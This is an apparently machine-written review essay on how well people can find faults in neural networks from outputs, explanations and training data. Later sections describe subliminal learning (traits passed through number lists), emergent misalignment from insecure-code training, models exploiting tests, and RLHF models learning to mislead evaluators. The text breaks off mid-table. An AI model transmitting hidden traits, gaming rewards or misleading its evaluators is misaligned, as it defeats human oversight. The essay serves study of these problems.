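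Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain much more information about unknown cues than this suggests. They replaced the human user with a second machine-learning model, trained to tell explanations of networks that rely on a spurious cue from explanations of networks that don't. For each cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind on simple computer-generated shapes. The second model learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind. Its accuracy on explanations of the other 60 is the *Explainer Divergence Score*, where 50% is no better than guessing.

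In one of the two sets of shapes, heat maps scored between 98.7% and 100%, depending on the cue. Scores were almost as high for images from an unrelated class that contained no cue, even though their heat maps showed nothing obvious that a person could have used. In the other set, scores were between 72% and 83%.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three measures from the 2022 study. The measures use a different similarity scale for each kind of explanation, so they can't be used to compare heat maps with concept scores. Their raw values can also mislead. In a test with artificial heat maps, ideal maps scored 1.000 for known spurious signal detection, but random noise scored 0.965. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise.

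The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the explanation contains the information, while the user study measured whether people could act on it. The second model also had an advantage over people given no warning, because it had trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same cue. The experiment doesn't show that it would recognise a kind of cue that was absent from its training. Computing these heat maps also requires access to the network's internals, so the result isn't evidence that the same information is available from outputs.

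### Knowing what the training data contain

Someone who knows the training data can suspect a fault that she would never suspect from the outputs alone. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, using film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They deleted every negative sentence that contained the word "movie" and trained BERT on the rest. The model then got 47.5% of test sentences containing "movie" right, about what it would get by guessing.

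Someone who reads the sentences left after the deletion one at a time will find nothing wrong, because each is a genuine sentence with the correct label. In an earlier version of this experiment, other researchers inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones. Idahl and colleagues think readers would notice that change, since it produces sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level".

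But the fault is obvious to someone who counts the words. Idahl and colleagues describe a cue by two numbers:

- *Coverage* is the proportion of all examples that contain the cue.
- *Productivity* is the proportion of those examples that have the cue's most common label.

After the deletion, "movie" appears only in positive sentences, so its productivity is 100%. Karpathy advises reading through thousands of examples, which might not reveal this, and sorting them by anything measurable, which probably would.

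The fault is much harder to find from the outputs, because fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain "movie". A tester who reads 20 randomly chosen sentences with the model's answers has at least a 51% chance of seeing none that contain the word. She would need to read about 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. She also can't rely on the overall score, because the fault lowers it by less than two percentage points, even if the model would otherwise have got all the "movie" sentences right. If the test set were missing the same sentences, the fault wouldn't show up at all, as with the hospital tag.

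Counting, however, flags too many words as suspicious. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and 1,000 rare words that each appear in five reviews. By chance alone, about 31 of them would appear only in positive reviews. Most of these are probably harmless, but a table of counts can't show which ones the model has learned to use.

A model may also ignore a cue that is plainly in the data. Idahl and colleagues note that this is likely if another rule is simpler and works better. Some models can't use certain cues at all. For example, a model that ignores word order can't learn a cue that depends on a word's position.

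Someone who knows the data still has to test the model. She could take negative reviews that contain the word "film", change it to "movie", and see whether the model's answers become positive. Because she knows the training data, she may know which fault to test for, and so how to build a conflict input like this one.

The two user studies don't show how often people manage this in practice. Some participants in the 2022 study saw influential training images, but neither study compared people who knew how the training set was put together with people who didn't.

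### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Even complete knowledge of what the training data contain may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
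2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes outputs "cat", although its training data contain no words. Someone could read all the data without finding a reason to ask the model about animals.

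Schrodi and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Nief and colleagues, traced the effect to the few places where the cat-loving teacher would choose a different digit from an ordinary model. When they left these digits out of the training signal, the effect disappeared. An investigator could look for such digits by comparing the two models' predictions, but couldn't recognise them by reading the numbers.

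Knowing where the data came from would help her more. If she knew that the numbers came from a model told to love cats, she would have a reason to ask the student about cats. Knowing a training set includes knowing both its contents and its origin, and here only the origin gives a clue.

Subliminal learning also seems to be fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it in models whose weights are public, mainly a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and found that it depends on the training method. They used *LoRA*, a cheap way to train a model further. It leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

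W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B is a tall, narrow table of numbers with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The *rank*, r, limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales it. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means learning 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights in the ordinary way.

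Whether the trait showed also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, the student models learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's usual system prompt in place. When tested with the same prompt, they mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, they did so in only 12.9%, so a tester who left it out would have seen little sign of the trait.

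These limits may not apply to all models. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether it has the same weaknesses. Their evidence therefore supports the claim in their title better for the public models they tested than for language models in general.

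### Narrow training with broad effects

With subliminal learning, the data look harmless. In other cases the data are visibly bad, but people who know this still look for the fault in the wrong place. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models further on examples of insecure code. The models wrote insecure code, as a developer who knew the data would expect, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

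*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, meaning that the researchers committed to their plan before collecting answers. This is more direct evidence than researchers' recollections of being surprised, because it doesn't depend on hindsight. It suggests that expertise in the field was not enough to predict what this training would do.

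The fault is not hard to see in the outputs if someone asks questions outside the model's training field. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field eight times. The answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model. If every question were equally likely to get a misaligned answer, asking the medical model ten questions outside medicine would produce at least one misaligned answer about 96% of the time. But a developer who thinks only about the training data would probably ask it medical questions.

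One explanation is that a model can produce the answers that training rewards either by learning to misbehave only in the narrow task or by becoming harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow solution, but the general one is more stable and efficient. If so, a developer who knows the data can work out which solutions are possible but not which one training will favour.

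Researchers also disagree about what the harmful answers mean. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the same insecure code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a question from the original study, the model replied that it would make kindness mandatory and set up a network of "empathy centers". The paper suggests that the training removed a filter on what the model says rather than giving it bad aims. One answer is weak evidence, but the same harmful outputs could come from either mechanism.

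The measured rates warrant some caution too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change them substantially. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this effect to the lengths of the responses. When they evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the rapid realignment disappeared, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Someone could know the subject and quality of every example without thinking to compare their lengths.

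The model's state before training matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activations on a set of test questions before any narrow training. From these recordings, they could predict how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be afterwards. So the models already contained some information about where the fault would appear, which a person could not have found by studying only the training data.

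## How accurately people work out what a model relies on

If someone gives a dog-breed classifier a low rating, we know that she wouldn't sell it, but not what she thinks is wrong with it. Other experiments have asked people which features a model relies on, what it will output next, or when to overrule it. The main ones date from 2016 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Most participants were crowd workers or students rather than people who train networks professionally.

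### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known of these experiments, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*"Why Should I Trust You?"*, 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten new photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

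Next, the students saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the snow. The explanations came from LIME, a method the paper introduced. LIME hides different patches of a photograph, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight, so it needs only black-box access.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
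| Students who mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Twelve students thought of snow without any help, probably because the two mistakes were conflict inputs. The explanations may be much of the reason the other 13 students thought of it, but the experiment can't show how much they helped, because everyone saw the photographs twice and no group took a second look without explanations. The problem was also easy. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that this classifier had only two labels and an obvious bias, so the result may not carry over to more complicated networks.

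### Peekies and Stretchies

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people find biases better than looking at inputs and outputs does. They had reason to doubt this because, for example, ordinary users had noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white people over people of colour.

The team needed a task in which they knew the right answer and the participants had no prior knowledge, so they wrote Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of imaginary animal. Each animal has four blocks for a spine and four for legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair is moved inwards on a *Peeky* and outwards on a *Stretchy*.

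The position of the movable legs is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 an animal could be either. The team then planted two biases:

- **Colour.** Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The colours became evenly mixed as the legs became easier to read. Colour therefore helped the network exactly where the legs didn't.
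- **Block shape.** Animals that were clearly Peekies had mostly cubic blocks, and animals that were clearly Stretchies had mostly round ones. Among the ambiguous animals, shape was random. It went with the right answer but added nothing that the legs didn't already show.

The background colour and the animal's posture had no connection with the label.

A network may not learn a bias in the data, so to check, the team compared the network's outputs on pairs of images that differed in one attribute. They counted how often its answer flipped, and measured how well a straight line predicted the change in output score from the change in the attribute (R², where 1 is perfect).

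| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the blocks' shape flipped the answer only slightly more often than bending the animal did, but shape tended to push the score in a particular direction, while bending pushed it either way at random. The team counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant. This classification is sensible, but it depends on how "relies on" is defined. A participant who said that the background mattered was wrong by this standard, although changing the background sometimes changed the answer.

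### What the participants saw

The network was 96.7% accurate. Each participant saw it through one of three displays, and every display had the same number of images.

The first was an outputs-only baseline, which arranged 50 images in five columns by the network's output score, from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy. Someone could look across the columns and see what changed.

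The second showed *counterfactuals*, altered versions of an image that change the network's output. The network turns an image into a list of internal features, z, and computes the score as w·z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to z raises the score by α(w·w). The network can also run backwards, turning the new features into an image that it scores higher by exactly that amount. Each row of the display showed one animal gradually turning from a Peeky into a Stretchy.

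The third showed *concepts*, recurring patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's activations. Each concept came with five example images in which the relevant region was highlighted.

The participants were fluent English speakers with an academic degree. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their display, and had to pass a test after each one. They then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and gave a reason. The team recruited 240 people and kept the answers of 192. Most of the others were excluded because their reasons showed that they had badly misunderstood the task.

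| Correct answers | Outputs only | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

People who saw concepts did much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, so the display must have misled them. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. But colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting an animal can't show which of the two matters. One participant complained that every image had the whole animal highlighted, when she would have expected only the legs and part of the spine.

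The averages for outputs and counterfactuals did not differ significantly, but this was the net result of two differences that roughly cancelled out. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but also led more of them to suspect that the background mattered. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly. Of the 21 participants who said they had noticed this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine decided that the change was too small to matter. The team had not planned the comparisons of single attributes, so these are less reliable than the comparison of averages.

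### Why people missed the colour bias

Only 42 of the 71 people who saw outputs alone judged colour correctly. If all 71 had guessed, at least 42 would have been right about 8% of the time. In an earlier study with the same display, 21 of 43 people judged colour correctly. So there is little evidence that people could find the colour bias from outputs, although they did well on the legs and the blocks.

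Participants' written reasons suggest that many missed the colour bias because they were looking for a rule without exceptions. One, who had noticed blue animals of both kinds, wrote: "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way failed to find the bias, while those who thought in terms of "more likely" coped better with exceptions.

Suppose 70% of the ambiguous Stretchies are red and 70% of the ambiguous Peekies are blue. A network that classifies these animals by colour will get 70% of them right, compared with 50% by guessing, so training rewards it for using colour. But a person who rejects colour as soon as she sees a blue Stretchy will almost always reject it, because the chance that ten ambiguous Stretchies are all red is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. She will see even more exceptions among the clearer animals, because their colours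 are more evenly mixed.

Block shape was easier to see because it was strongly linked to the label across most of the dataset. People were therefore better at finding the bias that stood out in the images than the one that influenced the network more.

The experiment was also easier than real debugging because participants chose from a list of five attributes that contained every right answer. An engineer has to think of the animal's colour, or the tag on the X-ray, before she can check whether it matters. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had to think of snow themselves, though snow is easier to spot than a slight excess of red.

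### Outputs alone as the standard of comparison

In Sixt and colleagues' study, people using counterfactuals were 84.5% accurate, but people using the baseline, which was outputs sorted into columns, did nearly as well. Without that baseline, the result would have looked like strong evidence that counterfactuals work. Alqaraawi and colleagues criticize Ribeiro and colleagues' studies of text classifiers for having no group without explanations. Participants in those studies did well, but they might have done equally well without the explanations.

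The strength of the baseline also matters. A column of labels gives people less information than a grid sorted by score, so an explanation that beats the labels might not beat the grid. Sixt and colleagues propose their grid as a benchmark for future studies because it is simple, needs only black-box access and is hard to beat. However, it requires the model to give scores as well as answers. Participants also couldn't submit their own images, which black-box access allows. By changing only an animal's colour, they could have repeated the team's own test.

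### Predicting the next output

A person who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background, using a network that detects objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in the new one. Half also saw heat maps of the examples, and half saw output scores.

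People who saw heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Output scores made no significant difference. These results are poor, since someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57%. The team had chosen the photographs so that the network was wrong about eight of the 14.

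Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms, where it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% respectively for these errors, probably for the people who saw heat maps. The team cautions that the study wasn't designed to compare these cases, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing.

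The heat maps did change what people paid attention to. When asked which features the network used, people who saw the maps named parts of the animal, such as its legs or outline, in 84% of their answers. For people without maps the figure was 55%, and they more often mentioned the background or colour. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a heat map can't highlight properties of the whole image, such as low contrast or poor lighting, and people who follow the map may overlook them.

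Participants in that study never learned whether their predictions were right, so practice with feedback might help. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as being about baseball, and told them whether their predictions were right. The photographs came in three blocks of 20, and the classifier was right about exactly 14 in each block.

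| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Photograph, with similar images from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always assuming that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People who saw only the photographs never predicted the classifier's answers as accurately as someone who assumed it was always right. Theorizing about its mistakes lost them more correct predictions than it gained them. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers also found that people didn't learn to predict an image classifier over several trials.

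The second group did better in the later blocks because they also saw the four images closest to the photograph in the network's internal features. If these neighbours were mostly baseball pictures, the classifier was likely to answer "baseball". One of the more successful participants had expected bats and gloves to matter, but decided during the experiment that the field and the players' uniforms were more important. However, the extra images also made people worse at identifying the photographs themselves, and their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92–93%.

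The results also depend on the images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues ran a much larger prediction study, with 1,150 people and three sets of images. Some heat maps helped people predict the outputs of a husky-and-wolf classifier and a leaf classifier. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, people predicted no better with any of the heat maps than with no explanation.

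One plausible reason is that a heat map shows which part of an image a network relies on, but not which property of that part. That is enough to tell whether the network uses the snow or the dog, but not to tell what it uses when two kinds of animal differ in the colour or texture of the same patch of fur. Sixt and colleagues built this problem into Two4Two by putting colour and shape in the same place. The husky-and-wolf result is therefore real, but it comes from the kind of problem that suits heat maps best.

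### Catching a model's mistakes

People also have to decide when to accept a model's answer and when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that a clearer view of a model can make people worse at this.

In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied certain features of an apartment by fixed weights and added the results. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of those features or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights.

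People who saw the weights of a model with two features were better at predicting its output, but no more likely to follow its advice when this would have helped them. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as when the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them, so they paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment.

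Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against generalising from the first of these results, since predicting such a model's output takes only arithmetic. The result about mistakes is more likely to generalise, because a network with millions of weights is unlikely to be less distracting than a formula with two. The experiments also show that a display can make people better at one judgement and worse at another, so people who predict a model's output well may still miss its errors.

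Those experiments tested members of the public, and experts might know what to look for. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, whose work includes finding faults in models. They observed 11 using two popular explanation tools and surveyed another 197. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. This suggests that professional experience doesn't protect people from reading too much into an explanation, though the study didn't directly test whether experts can judge a model from its outputs.

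Sometimes people notice a fault and accept the model anyway. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the main study asked about relevance instead of fitness. This also makes the dog-breed studies harder to interpret, because a participant who rated the spurious model 4 out of 5 may have missed the spurious cue or seen it and decided that it didn't matter.

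### Practice at debugging

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people judge a model better if they first practise finding its mistakes. The 234 crowd workers in the study had to decide whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone who had never stayed there. They made their own decision first, then saw a language model's answer with ten influential words highlighted, and could change their minds.

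Everyone judged ten reviews, then worked through eight practice reviews, then judged ten more. The model was right about eight reviews in each set of ten. Three of the four groups practiced with a debugging exercise in which they corrected the highlights, said whether the model's answer was right, and got feedback. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The exercise didn't help. People in the debugging groups thought the model had been right about roughly six reviews in ten, both before and after it. Their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, when they would have reached 80% by always accepting the model's answer. They also became less willing to switch to the model's answer when they disagreed with it at first, doing so 34% of the time before the exercise and 28% afterwards.

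He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the model too little because they saw its weaknesses early on. The model got half of the practice reviews wrong, compared with a fifth of the others, so anyone who treated the practice reviews as a fair sample would have underestimated it. A developer who spends her day looking at a model's worst errors could make the same mistake.

But the exercise may not have caused the fall in accuracy. The changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which did no debugging. The study took people 51 minutes on average, so they may have been tired by the end.

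The exercise was also an unusual kind of debugging. The researchers had adjusted the "correct" highlights by hand to match written guidelines on spotting fake reviews, so participants learned which words ought to matter rather than which ones the model relied on. They also couldn't edit a review and see whether the answer changed. The study is good evidence that a short exercise of this type doesn't improve people's judgement of a model, but it provides little evidence about the debugging intuition that developers build up over years of training networks.

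The model got eight of the first ten reviews right. The quarter of participants who did best on those reviews estimated that it had got 6.9 right, while the quarter who did worst estimated 4.7. People who know more about a task may be better at judging a model that performs it. But participants could also do well by accepting the model's answers, so those who already thought highly of it had an advantage.

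### Whether a view inside would help

Given these disappointing results, one could argue that people need to see the network's parts. A popular way to show them is *feature visualisation*, in which a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a chosen unit. The result is often a strange but recognisable picture, full of eyes or fur, for example.

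Supporters of the method think it shows what causes the unit to respond. Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs. It might be detecting the whole face or only the eyes, and ordinary photographs can't easily show which, because they usually include both. A picture made for the unit could contain only the part it responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit detects eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. Different groups saw different reference images to help them:

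| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit, and two variations on these | 66% to 67% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs. Even people with no reference images did better than chance, probably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the result.

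The network in that experiment was a version of GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Newer networks might be easier to understand because their decisions are more human-like, and larger ones might have enough units for each feature to have its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks with between 6.8 and 89 million weights, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

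Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. With photographs as the reference images, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

The 80% figure also overstates people's understanding, because the two new photographs were the most extreme in the whole collection. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but they learned little from this about how it responded to ordinary photographs.

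These experiments don't show that internal access is useless, because they covered only single units and the two most common ways of explaining them. The team acknowledges that a network may spread a feature over many units, in which case no single unit has a simple meaning for people to find.

Testing other methods on people is expensive. The team estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) has since introduced an automatic measure that correlates well with people's scores. It could help researchers design networks that are easier to understand, though they would still need to test people to confirm that the networks were in fact easier to understand.

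Internal access helped people in two of the earlier experiments. The counterfactual animals came from running a network backwards, and the neighbouring baseball pictures came from a network's internal features. People compared ordinary images, as they would when looking at outputs, and didn't have to interpret a unit, but the network's internals determined which images they compared.

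## Judging language models by their answers and explanations

A tester who knows dogs can easily see that "Great Pyrenees" is the wrong label for a pug. A language model's mistakes can be harder to spot, because it can give a wrong answer in a fluent paragraph with reasons. A reader who asked because she didn't know the answer has little to judge it by except how convincing the paragraph is.

Developers also usually train language models partly on human approval, which rewards answers that look right to the people who rate them. A language model can give a *self-explanation*, which is an account of how it reached an answer, including any reasoning it writes before answering. A self-explanation is more output from the same network rather than a view of its mechanism, so it needs checking like any other output.

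### Guessing what else a model can do

People often try a model on a few questions and then decide what to use it for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict a model's answers to new questions from the answers they have seen.

In one of their examples, model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B also answers questions on multivariable calculus correctly, but fails on single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. B is at least as good as A on every question. But a user who tries both might correctly conclude that A can only do arithmetic and wrongly assume that B can do any mathematics. If she then asks A only about arithmetic and divides her questions to B equally among arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus, A is always right and B is right two-thirds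 of the time.

The team writes a model's performance in use as:

Σ<sub>x</sub> h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. A benchmark fixes these shares in advance, but in real use they depend on what the user believes about the model.

To measure such beliefs, the team ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements.

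For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the team trained BERT to find pairs that would change it. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that mistakes affect people more than successes do. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change in belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

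People's expectations were often wrong when a model lacked an ability that a person with its other abilities would have. For example, Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

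The team then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. For each question, the score was:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the estimated belief that it would be right. The weight α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. An α of 1 suits someone who relies on a model when she is at least 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. The team scaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. These are three of the eight models:

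| Model | Relies on it at 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best in the first column and worst in the last. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

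However, the differences in the last column are small, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, roughly 61%. The safer conclusion is that people were about equally overconfident in strong and weak models on the questions those models got wrong. People also formed each belief after seeing a single answer, while a regular user sees hundreds, and the team expects people's beliefs to change as they get to know these models.

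### How much readers believe

In two experiments, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

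The team compared these estimates with the probability that each model itself assigned to its answer, which participants couldn't see. To find out how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results of the first experiment, in which 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations:

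| Model | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could recover little of it from the explanations.

Readers also thought the answers to the multiple-choice questions were more accurate than they were. For GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from the real accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. The choice of questions may explain part of this gap, because the team deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, so even someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did here. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong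 ones.

In the second experiment, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and more confident when an explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers of long explanations did so 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw only a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

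The team then simulated a model whose wording matches its probabilities by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. This narrowed both gaps, so developers could help readers considerably by changing how models express doubt. It didn't make people's answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because people who recognise that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

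Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it. This is weak evidence about whether knowing a topic helps, because participants rated their own knowledge and most were not specialists.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more certain than they should. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training a model on their preferences may lead it to write more of them. The words most likely to follow a model's answer may also be ones that support it.

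### Training on approval

The first of these explanations concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a language model's outputs, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to get higher predicted ratings. A reward model can give a high score to a wrong answer, as can the software tests that some models learn to exploit.

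*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a small version of Llama-2 answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to check each answer against the story and choose between two options. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own test cases.

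The team trained the story model in two versions. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether they came from before or after this training:

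| Training reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
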